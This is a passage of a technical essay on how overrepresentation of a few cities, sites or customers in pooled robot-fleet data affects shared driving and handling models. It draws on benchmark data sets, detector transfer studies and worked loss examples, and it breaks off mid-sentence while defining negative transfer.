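# Skew toward a few cities, sites or customers in the pooled training data of robot fleets

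## How fleet data trains one model, and what skew means

A robot fleet is a set of robots, such as robotaxis, warehouse arms or delivery robots, that one operator or supplier runs and whose recordings it can pool. Each robot records what its sensors register and what it did in response. The company trains one model on the pooled recordings and installs it on every robot, so a mistake by a robot in one city can help improve robots in another. But some places may supply more recordings than others. A robotaxi firm opens its cities one at a time, and one customer may run most of a warehouse supplier's machines. The shared model then learns mostly from the early cities or that customer's sites. The question is whether robots elsewhere get a worse model as a result.

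### From recordings to a shared model

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes the loop at a large scale, with up to 96 robots on five handling tasks, including packing phones. Demonstrations and corrections from human experts are used to train a first policy, the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The robots then practise on their own. After each attempt, an operator resets the scene and marks the attempt a success or a failure. Successful attempts go into a common store. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end and searches the store for successful attempts that passed through a similar moment. Those stretches are then used more often in training, which teaches the model to imitate the actions recorded in the successes. The robots then run the new version and collect more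 attempts.

With 96 robots, the success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. This is a fair test of whether learning carries over to another machine, but it doesn't show whether learning carries over to another place. The procedure also does nothing to balance one site against another. If four fifths of the robots are in one warehouse, roughly four fifths of the stored successes will come from there. After a failure at a small site, the procedure can retrieve useful examples only if some robot has already succeeded at something that looks similar.

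Models that learn to drive by imitation usually imitate people. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) presents nuPlan, a data set of 1,282 hours of driving that the robotaxi developer Motional recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Humans did all the driving, because a model that imitates an automated car may learn that car's faults. Software then labelled the surrounding traffic and the traffic lights and sorted the recordings into 73 types of situation. On the Las Vegas Strip, the cars drove between hotels and casinos because those are typical routes for Motional's robotaxi. The team also left out night driving and heavy rain, which would have spoiled the automatic labelling. So an operator shapes the data at least twice, when it decides where to drive and when it decides what to keep.

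Commercial driving models learn from more than imitation. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one foundation model (a large general model that others build on) behind the robotaxi company's driver, its simulator and a "critic" that grades the driving. In a later post, Waymo (2026) argues that replaying recordings is not enough, because the recorded traffic ignores whatever the car does, and that simulated traffic that reacts to the car makes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) possible. Waymo (2026) builds its newest simulator on Genie 3, a model pre-trained on a very large and varied set of videos, arguing that a simulator trained only on a firm's own road data learns from limited experience. These are a company's descriptions of its own product, but if they are right, the city shares of a fleet's recordings describe only part of what the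 final model learned from.

### Skew needs a reference

A site is any place or customer by which an operator groups its data, such as a city, a warehouse or a client. Skew is a mismatch between each site's share of the training data and its share of the work the model will do. A dominant site supplies a large share of the data, and a minority site supplies little or none.

If site *i* supplies a share *pᵢ* of the data and will account for a share *qᵢ* of the work, one simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance, ½ Σ|*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|. It is the fraction of the data that would have to come from different sites for the data shares to match the work shares. The *pᵢ* can be counted directly, but the *qᵢ* depend on what one wants to know, and there are at least three reasonable choices for them.

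An operator might have 80% of its data and 80% of its robots in city A, with the other 20% of both in city B. Next year it plans to have 40% of its robots in A, 20% in B and 40% in a new city C. The mismatch is zero if the data is compared with where the robots work now, 40% if it is compared with where the operator plans to have them next year, and 47% if it is compared with equal service, which weights the three cities equally.

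The zero is less reassuring than it sounds, because robots record where they work. Fleet data will therefore tend to match current work more or less automatically, apart from what the operator filters out and the extra recordings older sites have had time to accumulate. Measured against current work, skew is small almost by definition. The complaint about skew is stronger when the reference is next year's work or equal service. Next year's work is the natural reference for a company that means to expand. Equal service is closer to a standard of fairness, since a client with 3% of the robots has presumably paid for robots that work and gains little from a good average across everybody else's buildings.

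A data set can also be divided evenly between cities and still hold little variety. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a widely used public driving data set of 1,000 20-second scenes, is divided about 55 to 45 between Boston and Singapore. Yet many of its scenes revisit the same streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) cites an overlap of about 85% between the places in its standard splits. *Memorize What Matters* (2024) drew 267 videos of just 20 locations from about ten weeks of nuPlan driving in Las Vegas, an average of more than 13 passes per location. Equal hours don't guarantee equal variety either. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) compared about 120 hours of nuPlan driving from each of Boston and Singapore, and counted 219 situations involving a roundabout in Boston and 508 in Singapore.

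In the opposite case, a single large city contains many conditions. The useful concept here is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, hours and other conditions for which the developer intends the system. nuPlan covers four cities but no night driving. nuScenes covers only two cities, but 11.6% of its labelled frames are from night and 19.4% are from rain. For a robot that will work at night, nuScenes is the better match on that point. An operator can apply the same formula to conditions, for example with *p* and *q* as shares of night and day, and probably should, since a site is only a stand-in for the conditions found there. The choice of cities still matters, because data from Boston, however varied, will not include traffic that keeps to the left.

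### The effective number of sites

A simpler measure of concentration, the effective number of sites, needs no reference. It is 1/Σ*p*², where *p* is each site's share of the data. The sum Σ*p*² is the chance that two recordings drawn at random come from the same site. With four equal sites, that chance is one quarter, so the effective number is 4. If one site supplies all the data, the effective number is 1.

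One example is *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark used in much recent research on driving models. It filters a 120-hour release of nuPlan for difficulty. It drops any scene that a car could handle by holding its speed and heading, and any in which the human driver's path scores badly, which is usually a sign of faulty labels. Poh and colleagues counted where the remaining scenes come from, and the last row of the table is calculated from their shares.

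| City | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 73.9% | 26.4% | 33.5% |
| Boston | 10.8% | 20.8% | 30.7% |
| Pittsburgh | 9.2% | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| Singapore | 6.1% | 36.4% | 15.8% |
| Scenes | 85,109 | 18,179 | 12,146 |
| Effective number of cities | 1.75 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

For the training set, the squared shares are 0.546, 0.012, 0.008 and 0.004. They add up to 0.570, and one divided by that is 1.75, so by this measure the data from four cities is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two. The test set's figure is about 3.7, close to the 4 that an even split would give. About 40% of the training scenes would have to come from a different city for the training set to match the test set's mix.

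Las Vegas accounts for nearly all of that 0.570, so the effective number mainly measures how far one site dominates and changes little when a small site disappears. If every Singapore scene were replaced with one from Boston, the effective number would fall only from 1.75 to about 1.71, even though the training set would lose its only city with left-hand traffic.

The effective number also depends on how the data is grouped. By city, nuScenes scores 1.98 out of a possible 2. Caesar and colleagues also split Singapore into three districts, with 21.5%, 13.5% and 10% of the frames, and counting these separately gives 2.65 out of a possible 4. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that NAVSIM has no standard validation set, so researchers must take one from the official training scenes. The training and validation columns above together match the size of that official set, about 103,000 scenes. Combined,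 they put Singapore at about 11% and the effective number at about 2.1. That is still heavily concentrated, but it is a different figure for what many researchers would call the same data.

The measured skew also depends on the unit of counting. *SLEDGE* (2024) balanced its sample of nuPlan by taking one frame every 30 seconds from Las Vegas, every second from Boston and every two seconds from the other two cities. The wide spacing for Las Vegas suggests how heavily the raw hours lean toward that city. Sampling this way evens out the frame counts but adds no new streets in Boston.

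### How the benchmarks score driving

Studies on nuScenes mostly report L2 error and collision rate. L2 error is the average distance in metres between the path that the model plans and the path that the human driver took. Collision rate is the share of planned paths that would run into something. Collision rates can differ even where L2 errors are similar. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the planner SparseDrive only on Boston scenes and tested it in districts of Singapore. The L2 errors in One-North and Queenstown were 1.06 and 1.08 metres, while the collision rates were 0.45% and 0.10%.

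A worse problem with L2 error is that it penalises any departure from the human's path, even a safe one. *NAVSIM* notes that about three quarters of nuScenes situations involve driving straight ahead. A model that ignored its cameras and only extended the car's past motion reached record-low L2 errors.

NAVSIM's own score, the PDM score or PDMS, was a response to this. The model sees one moment of real sensor data and commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

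PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

and researchers usually multiply it by 100. NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0 if it hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a fixed object. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface and 0 if it doesn't. EP is progress along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. TTC drops to 0 if the car ever comes too close in time to a collision, and C is comfort, judged by acceleration and jerk. A plan that makes 80% of the possible progress and is otherwise faultless scores 91.7. If the same plan leaves the road it scores zero.

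The benchmark averages these scores over all scenes, so a mean of 90 can come from scores near 90 in every scene or from perfect scores in nine scenes out of ten and a zero in the tenth. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes EPDMS, a newer, extended version that adds checks and does not penalize a plan for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke. PDMS covers four seconds of driving in traffic that cannot react, and *S2Planner* warns against treating it as a measure of longer driving among road users who respond.

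### Rare events and different robots

Skew is easily confused with a shortage of rare events. In nuScenes, the most common labelled class appears about 10,000 times as often as the least common. If ambulances are equally rare in Boston and Singapore, rebalancing the data between the two cities won't add many more of them. Left-hand traffic looks like a rare event in NAVSIM's training set, at 6.1% of scenes, but a car in Singapore drives in it all the time. Checking whether an event is rare at the site where the robot works, or only in the pooled data, helps distinguish the two problems.

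Differences between robot bodies are a separate problem from skew. A model can fail in a new city because the cameras sit at a different height there, and *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which even small changes in sensor placement hurt performance significantly. The nuScenes team used two cars of the same model with identical sensor layouts in both its cities, and nuPlan used one type of vehicle throughout, so both datasets are good for studying the effect of location. In a company's fleet, location and vehicle may well change together, for instance if a new city also gets a new generation of vehicle, and then either change could explain a drop in performance there.

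### Research data clusters too

Each city's share of a private fleet's data is hard to find, so much of the evidence comes from public data, which is also concentrated in a few places. In an October 2026 survey, Yoo and colleagues found 647 papers since 2012 (642 in their appendix) that introduce a new real-world driving data set, from nearly 50 countries. Research still relies mainly on three of these data sets, KITTI (recorded around Karlsruhe), nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, which together cover a handful of cities in Germany, the United States and Singapore. China has produced the most data sets, but American and German ones receive the most citations.

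The survey team started with more than 26,000 papers that cite at least one of five well-known driving data sets. They used a language model to pick out the papers that seemed to present new recordings, then checked the results by hand. This method would have missed any data set whose paper cites none of the five, and the team acknowledges that citations are a rough proxy for use. Neither weakness seems large enough to overturn such a lopsided pattern.

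There is at least one big exception. *ReDrive* (2026) trained partly on an NVIDIA dataset with about 1,700 hours of data from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. That averages about 40 minutes per city, but most of the hours could still come from a few cities.

### The argument to be tested

The claim that skew makes the shared model worse for robots elsewhere can mean three things, depending on the comparison. A car in Pittsburgh may do worse than a car in Las Vegas simply because Pittsburgh is harder to drive in. It may do worse than it would have with a different mix of training data, which is the comparison most relevant to skew. Or it may do worse than it would with a model trained only on Pittsburgh recordings. This last case, called negative transfer, is a much stronger claim, because a small site usually has little data of its own to train on.

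With that in mind, the argument has five premises:

1. Fleet data is skewed toward a few sites.
2. Sites differ in ways that matter for what the robot should do.
3. Training on pooled data favours the dominant site.
4. The loss at other sites is large, and scores pooled over all sites can hide it.
5. More data from the dominant site does not repair the loss.

The first depends on the reference, as the example of the three cities showed, and is most plausible for operators that are expanding. If the second is false, the first hardly matters, because a robot would learn about as much from one warehouse aisle as from any other. The third could fail even if the first two hold, because a model with enough capacity might learn Las Vegas and Singapore equally well from very unequal amounts of data. The fifth matters more for how to correct skew than for whether skew does harm. If it were false,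 a company could keep recording where recording is cheapest and wait for the other sites to catch up.

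## What changes from one place to another

The second premise is that some differences between sites affect what the robot should do, and that how much they matter depends a good deal on the kind of difference. Two cities can also differ in many ways that don't harm a driving model. For example, Boston's brickwork has no bearing on when to brake in Pittsburgh.

Call the sensor readings *x* and the right output *y*. The output may be a label, such as "pedestrian", or an action, such as braking. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift between sites:

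- In covariate shift, p(x) differs but p(y|x), the probability that *y* is right given *x*, stays the same. Miami has palm trees and Boston doesn't, but a lorry stopped in the lane calls for braking in both. One warehouse may have brighter lamps than another, though the right way to grip a given carton is the same.
- In prior shift, p(y) differs but p(x|y), the way each kind of thing looks, stays the same. Pedestrians are common downtown and rare in a suburb. One client may ship mostly boxes and another mostly bags.
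- In conditional shift, p(y|x) itself differs. At a red light with nobody crossing, a driver who has stopped may turn right in most American cities, but not in New York City unless a sign allows it. One client may want dented cartons sent on, while another wants them set aside.

Prior shift can also change the best answer for an ambiguous input because, by Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) × p(y). *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) counts 2.0 million labelled pedestrians and 2.9 million vehicles in the San Francisco training scenes of the Waymo Open Dataset, and 210,000 pedestrians and 1.9 million vehicles in the suburban scenes. If a pedestrian is three times as likely as a vehicle to produce a certain blurred shape, these counts imply that the shape has about a 67% chance of being a pedestrian in San Francisco and 25% in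 the suburbs. A model that learned the San Francisco rates would label such shapes pedestrians in the suburbs and be wrong three times out of four, even though pedestrians look the same in both places.

### Snow and left-hand traffic

Real differences often mix these kinds. Snow changes the image, reduces the tyres' grip and lowers the right speed. If the camera shows the snow, this is still covariate shift, because slowing down is the right response to that image in any city. But an icy road at two degrees below zero can look just like a wet road at five above, and the right speed is different. This is conditional shift for a model that only has cameras, but adding a thermometer reading to the inputs turns most of it into covariate shift. So the kind of shift depends partly on what the robot measures, which an operator can change.

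Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so the street scene is mirrored and the correct lane is on the opposite side. A vehicle can tell which side to take from oncoming cars on a busy street, but an empty road without markings may look the same in both cities.

*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) tested whether flipped American images could prepare PilotNet, a network that steers from camera images, for driving on the left. Training on the flipped images alone led to misinterpretations, but following it with fine-tuning (further training) on real left-hand driving worked much better. Flipping alone perhaps fell short because a flipped street still looks American and the writing on its signs is reversed.

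### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

Much of the measured evidence on shift comes from 3D object detectors, which find road users and draw a box around each one. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on each of five data sets and tested them on the other four. KITTI comes from around Karlsruhe, Argoverse from Miami and Pittsburgh, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, Lyft from Palo Alto, and Waymo from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. The detectors used LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances as a cloud of points.

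The score was average precision, which is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, averaged over different levels of recall (the share of real cars found). A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than 70% of the total volume the two cover together. On the easiest cars in Waymo, those in full view within 30 metres, a detector trained on Waymo scored 85.3 out of 100 and one trained on KITTI scored 11.9.

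The German-trained detector scored so low partly because it drew the boxes too small around many of the cars it found. The average car box measures 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 metres in KITTI and 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 metres in Waymo. Even when the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one, they overlap by only 53%, so a detector that found an average Waymo car and drew an average KITTI box around it would be scored as missing the car. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in the other direction. When they tested on KITTI and lowered the required overlap to below 40%, detectors trained on the other data sets did about as well as the one trained on KITTI.

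They then tried several ways of correcting the sizes. The table gives the scores on the same easy Waymo cars.

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI, no correction | 11.9 |
| Difference in mean size added to each predicted box | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on KITTI scenes with cars resized to Waymo's mean | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 labelled Waymo scenes | 70.9 |
| Predicted sizes replaced with the true sizes | 77.1 |
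| Trained on Waymo | 85.3 |

Replacing the predicted sizes with the true ones closed 89% of the gap, the best evidence that size was the main problem. Matching only the mean size closed 56%. To match the mean, the team stretched every labelled car in the German scenes by the difference between the two means, stretched the laser points inside it to fit, and fine-tuned the detector on the result. Adding the difference to the predicted boxes instead did much less, and in several other pairings it lowered the score. According to the team, the detector already adjusts partly to the larger cars in front of it, so adding the full difference overshoots.

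Car size is best understood as prior shift. A LiDAR mostly hits the sides of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data. The same few points on a rear bumper should produce a longer box in Phoenix than in Karlsruhe, because long cars are more common there. This also explains why correcting for average car size alone helps so much. An operator could take that average from public sales figures. The correction worked only slightly less well with German and American sales data than with the data sets' own averages.

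Geography accounts for only part of the size difference. Waymo's labels put trucks and vans in the same class as cars, which raises the average size. Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2022) point out in *SAILOR* that labelling policy, as well as location, affects recorded sizes. In the sales data, the average American car was 75 centimetres longer than the average German one, close to the 78-centimetre difference between KITTI and the other data sets. But it was only 14 centimetres wider, compared with 37 in the data sets.

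Car size also explains less outside the comparison with Germany, since matching the mean sizes between the American data sets helped less and sometimes hurt. The sensors differ too, and Waymo has about ten times as many laser points per car as nuScenes. In the overhead view, which ignores height, the nuScenes detector scored 73.4 on its own easy cars and 89.0 on Lyft's, so a detector can score higher on another data set than on its own if the other sensor is better. Because the five data sets have five sensor layouts, their scores can't show the effect of a change of city alone.

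### San Francisco and its suburbs

Sun and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of location, because Waymo used the same kind of sensor suite throughout. They compared 409 training scenes from San Francisco with 389 from a suburban group, Phoenix and Mountain View combined.

Their score, APH, is average precision weighted by heading. A correct box that points exactly the right way gets full credit, one that is a quarter turn off gets half, and one that points backwards gets none. (The formula printed in the paper gives a perfect heading no credit, which must be a slip.)

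| Trained on | Vehicles, tested in San Francisco | Vehicles, tested in suburbs | Pedestrians, tested in San Francisco | Pedestrians, tested in suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 49.2 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 19.9 |
| Suburbs | 42.5 | 44.0 | 29.7 | 20.6 |
| Both | 50.3 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 25.7 |

In the suburbs, the vehicle detector trained in San Francisco scored 8.0 points lower than the one trained locally, according to the paper's text, or 7.3 points lower in its table, shown here. The text and table also differ on other results, but never on which detector did better. A shortage of examples can't explain the gap, because the San Francisco scenes contained about 50% more vehicles than the suburban ones. Training on a random half of the whole data set lowered the score by only 3.6 points.

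The results for pedestrians are harder to interpret. A detector trained in the suburbs lost 17.9 points in San Francisco (19.8 in the paper's text), but it had learned from about a tenth as many pedestrians as the one trained in San Francisco, so location and the amount of data may both have contributed. The San Francisco detector came within a point of the local one in the suburbs, and its extra examples seem to have made up for coming from a different place. This is mildly encouraging for a company whose recordings come mostly from one dense city.

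Pooling helped in three of the four columns. The exception is pedestrians in San Francisco, where the pooled detector did 1.6 points worse than the local one. San Francisco is the site with far more pedestrians. The drop would count as negative transfer, but it is small enough that it might be noise.

### What later detectors do

These two experiments are six or seven years old, and detectors have changed since. Researchers soon built corrections for size into training. *ST3D* (2021) randomly resized the objects in its training scenes so that the detector would not learn one typical size. But size errors persisted. *Towards Model Generalization for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2022) took a single-camera detector trained on nuScenes and tested it on KITTI, where it scored 0.6%. Substituting the true object heights raised the score to 9.8%, and substituting all the true dimensions raised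 it to 10.3%, about the same as detectors trained on KITTI.

Where car sizes are similar, the density of the laser points matters more. *Domain Generalization of 3D Object Detection by Density-Resampling* (2023) found that density is the main source of the gap between Waymo and nuScenes. *GBlobs* (2025), which describes objects by the local shape of their surfaces, reports gains of over 21 points when training on Waymo and testing on KITTI. The gain is relatively small when testing on nuScenes, because the method could not overcome the change from dense to sparse laser points.

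Camera layout affects a detector's performance separately from place. *CoIn3D* (2026) re-rendered the same nuScenes scenes as Waymo's cameras would have recorded them. On those images, its detector did almost as well after training on the nuScenes layout as after training on the Waymo layout. The streets were identical, so this part of the usual loss between data sets comes from the cameras rather than the place, and good engineering can remove most of it.

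Location still matters when the sensors stay the same. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCF*, trained a detector with cameras and LiDAR on clear daytime scenes from Singapore, then measured the error in its camera-based distance estimates for objects within 40 metres. The error averaged 1.78 metres in Singapore and 2.55 metres in Boston, where the nuScenes data was recorded with the same sensor layout. It averaged 2.27 metres at night and 3.01 metres in rain, so moving to Boston increased the error more than darkness did, but less than rain. Most of this detector's accuracy came from its LiDAR, however, so the extra 77 centimetres of camera error does not necessarily mean that it missed more cars.

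Researchers are still building tests for this problem. *MAGneT-3D* (August 2026) introduces a benchmark for camera-based detectors that track objects over time, and shows that even the typical positions of objects around the car differ significantly between data sets. Differences in sensors, labels and car sizes explain much of the large performance drop first reported between data sets, but performance still drops in a new place when tests keep the sensors the same.

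### When the same label means something else

A detector can also find an object and outline it well but give it the wrong name. In *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on 10,547 images from six continents. Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to each object. It is scored from 0 to 1 by how much the marked area overlaps the true area.

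One of the strongest models did nearly as well on people and cars in Africa as in Europe, but on buses it scored 0.17 in Africa and 0.43 in Europe. Minibuses are common in Africa, and a model trained on German streets can mistake them for large cars or vans. Nair and colleagues then merged cars, buses and trucks into one class, so that a well-outlined bus no longer scored zero for being labelled as the wrong type of vehicle. The score rose to 0.52 in Africa and 0.54 in Europe. Motorcycles in Africa often have thin wheels and are mistaken for bicycles. Their score rose less, from 0.24 to 0.34.

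The African result comes from 154 images with 80 buses, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Faster-RCNN, an older detector, didn't fit the pattern. It scored slightly higher on African buses than on European ones before the classes were merged, and merging widened the differences between continents. But merging reduced the variation in bus scores for all four segmentation models.

Whether the wrong name matters depends on what the robot does next. If it only needs to avoid hitting the vehicle, "four-wheeler" is enough, and Nair and colleagues suggest such coarse labels for models that have to work in new regions. If it also needs to allow for passengers stepping into the road, it has to tell a van from a minibus.

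Sometimes differences in labelling rules create conditional shift. *UniFlow* (2025) notes that a "bicycle" includes the rider in Waymo but not in nuScenes, so the same laser points can have two different correct labels. It suggests this may be why combining data sets can give worse detectors than training on one alone. Pooled training did help with *UniFlow*'s own task, estimating how each laser point moves, which needs no class labels. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) got around the mismatch by mapping every data set's labels to a common, coarser set. A warehouse supplier could meet the same problem if two clients defined a damaged parcel differently.

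### Which gaps a correction can close

Under covariate shift, data from different sites don't conflict, so a large enough model with enough examples from each site could in principle be right everywhere. In practice, the model has too few examples from some sites. Prior shift has a simple remedy if someone knows the local rates or averages, as with car sizes. Neither adding examples nor correcting for local rates is guaranteed to work, but in both cases an operator knows what to look for.

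Handling conditional shift requires information that may be missing from the sensor readings. Training on New York intersections won't enable a car to follow the city's ban on turning right on red if the car has no information about its location. Similarly, a robot arm can't follow a customer's rule for dented cartons if nothing in the image shows whose carton it is holding. More cameras won't help in these cases, but a map, a written rule or the customer's name might.

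There is some evidence that such information can help a lot. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate of a driving planner trained in Boston from 42% to over 90% in simulated Singapore traffic. They let it practise on local maps, with local speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. The simulator supplied the positions of nearby cars and lanes directly, so the study didn't test whether the system could recognise a minibus, but the result suggests that the map contained much of the information the planner lacked.

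A shared model that gets no such signal has to respond the same way to identical inputs, so if two sites require different responses to the same input, it will be wrong at one of them.

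## Why a shared model favours the site that supplies most data

The third premise is that training on pooled data favours the dominant site. That site does get more weight in training, but the extra weight harms other sites only if one model can't serve them all well at once.

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get further from the recorded ones. If site *i* supplied *nᵢ* of the *N* recordings, and the average loss on those is *Lᵢ*, the pooled loss is

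L = (1/N) Σ nᵢLᵢ = Σ pᵢLᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the site's share of the data. Suppose site A supplies 90% of the data and site B 10%. A change to the model that lowers A's loss by 0.01 then lowers the pooled loss even if it raises B's loss by 0.08.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) shows that when every recording counts equally, the loss measured on a sample approaches its true value fastest as the sample grows. By the paper's formula, giving A and B equal total weight would make the measurement about as reliable as counting every recording equally in a sample 36% of the size.

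If a single model can reach the lowest possible loss at both site A and site B, that model also minimises the pooled loss, whatever share of the data each site supplies. B can still do worse because it supplied too few examples, because its correct answers conflict with A's, or because the model is too small to learn both sites well.

### A compromise between two following gaps

Suppose, as an invented example, that vehicles should stay 2.0 seconds behind the one in front at site A and 4.0 seconds at site B. If the model can't tell the sites apart, it has to learn one gap *g* for both. With squared error as the loss, training minimises

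0.9(g − 2)² + 0.1(g − 4)²

The slope of this curve is 1.8(g − 2) + 0.2(g − 4), which is zero at g = 2.2. The squared error is then 0.04 at A, 3.24 at B and 0.36 averaged over all recordings. Ten times as many recordings in the same proportions would still give 2.2 seconds. Weighting the sites equally would give 3.0 seconds and a squared error of 1 at each, but a single value still could not fit both sites.

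The result also depends on the loss. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes absolute error, rather than squared error, as the standard loss for models that imitate drivers. In this example, absolute error is lowest at exactly 2.0 seconds, so B's recordings have no influence until B supplies half the data.

If the model can distinguish the sites, it can learn 2.0 seconds for A and 4.0 for B instead of a compromise between them. B's only remaining disadvantage is that it has fewer examples. If individual drivers' gaps vary around the right value with a standard deviation of one second, the average of *n* recordings misses that value by a squared error of about 1/*n*. With 900 recordings from A and 100 from B, that is about 0.001 at A and 0.01 at B. B's error is nine times as large, but both are tiny, and B's will shrink as its robots record more. Real driving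 is harder because it involves many situations, some of which may occur only two or three times in B's recordings.

Often a model has only partial evidence of which site an image came from. The best gap under squared error is then 2 × P(A) + 4 × P(B), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of each site given the image. If a kind of image is three times as common at B as at A, Bayes' rule gives B a probability of only 25%, because A supplies nine times as many images overall. The model then learns a gap of 2.5 seconds. The gap would be 3.0 seconds if the image were nine times as common at B, and 3.8 seconds if it were 81 times as common.

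Something similar can happen even when the same rule holds everywhere. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a single line fitted to two groups with noisy inputs. The noise flattens the line, which pulls predictions towards the population average, and the line is less biased for the larger group. So if the right gap depends on the road's grip and the camera measures grip poorly, the model will choose gaps closer to those that suit the typical grip in the pooled data, most of which comes from A.

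### When the choice is between two actions

The error takes a different form when the model chooses between discrete actions. Suppose, as before, that client A wants dented cartons sent on and client B wants them set aside, and that nothing in the image shows whose carton it is. If 90% of the dented cartons in the training data are A's, the model assigns "send on" a probability of 90%. A robot that always takes the most likely action will then handle all of A's dented cartons correctly and all of B's incorrectly, for a pooled error rate of 10%.

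If B's share of the data rises from 10% to 40%, the following gap increases from 2.2 to 2.8 seconds, which is an improvement for B. The carton robot's behaviour doesn't change until B supplies more than half of the examples, and then the robot gets every one of A's dented cartons wrong. A small client with an unusual rule may therefore gain nothing from a moderate increase in its share of the data.

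Averaging the actions from different sites can be worse than picking one of them. If site A supplies 90% of the data and site B supplies 10%, and drivers pass a parked van one metre to the right at A and one metre to the left at B, a model trained on squared error will steer 0.8 metres to the right at both. That might clip the van even at A.

### Competition for capacity

A model can also do badly at B because it is too small to learn everything in the data. Suppose it has room for one more skill and there are two candidates. One would lower A's loss by 0.02 and the pooled loss by 0.018. The other would lower B's loss by 0.15 but the pooled loss by only 0.015. Minimising the pooled loss favours the small improvement at A over the much larger one at B.

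*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studies this competition in language models whose training mix includes a small data set dense with facts. It compares a model with limited capacity to someone packing the most valuable load into a knapsack. The paper proves that the small data set becomes worth learning only above a certain share of the mix or a certain model size. Below that threshold, adding the data may not help at all. The paper also warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones. By the same reasoning, a robot company that tried B's recordings on a small prototype model could wrongly conclude that they were useless.

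It isn't clear how far this carries over to robots, because separate facts compete for a model's capacity, whereas much of what a car learns about braking at A is also useful at B. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence from driving. They trained a planner on data from 11 cities in three public data sets and varied the number of "heads", parallel parts of the network that adapt its image features to the city. They measured the planner's L2 error over the next 2.5 seconds.

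Going from one head to three reduced this error from 1.09 to 0.98 metres in cities with plenty of data, and from 1.27 to 1.22 metres in cities with fewer than 10,000 frames. With seven heads, the error was 1.00 metres in the first group and 1.27 again in the second. The additional heads helped the cities with less data least, which suggests that a lack of capacity wasn't their main problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks overfitted the small samples, which would mean these cities had too few examples. However, the differences are small, and the reported averages for all cities aren't quite consistent with the figures for the two groups.

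### Whether the network can tell where it is

The compromise over following gaps depended on the model being unable to tell A from B. One objection is that a large network with a camera usually can, because palm trees, road signs and the side of the road that other cars use all give clues to the city. The network can learn these clues without anyone labelling the recordings.

Results from the planner of Zhu and colleagues partly support this objection. Without location information, its average error was 1.16 metres. Adding the city as an input in the simplest way reduced the error only to 1.14 metres. Their own design reached 1.09 metres with three heads but 1.20 with one, so most of the gain may come from the additional heads rather than the city input. Singapore had relatively little data and is the only one of the 11 cities where traffic keeps left, yet the version without location information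 had an error of 1.10 metres there, slightly better than its average. It had presumably learned from the images which side to drive on, although Singapore's routes may also have been easier.

However, average performance over ordinary driving is a weak test of whether a model has learned local rules, because most moments call for the same action in every city. Zhu and colleagues argue that pooling data from different cities without location labels creates "an ill-posed problem with ambiguous samples". One of their examples is the "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which a driver turns left in front of oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. A model that doesn't expect this will pull away and then have to brake. Zhu and colleagues also gave their network the same image with different city labels. The network attended more to the middle and right of the image with the Boston label,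 and more to the left with the Singapore label.

The objection is weakest where rules differ between sites and nothing visible shows which one applies, as with New York's ban on turning right on red or a client's packing rule. A logo on the wall could identify the client, but if the client changes its rule, the logo stays the same and the old recordings still show the old rule.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) proves a related result for classifiers that serve different groups of people. It splits the difference in error between groups into parts due to bias, variance and noise. Differences in sample size affect the variance, so more examples can reduce that part. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. If noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their error rates only by using extra information or by making worse predictions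 than the best possible model. For the carton robot, the extra information would be the client's name.

### Negative transfer and unequal benefit

B's managers may reasonably ask whether they would be better off with their own model. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define negative transfer by a comparison of this kind. Train the same algorithm twice, once on B's data alone and once with the other sites' data added, and test both models at B. Negative transfer occurs if

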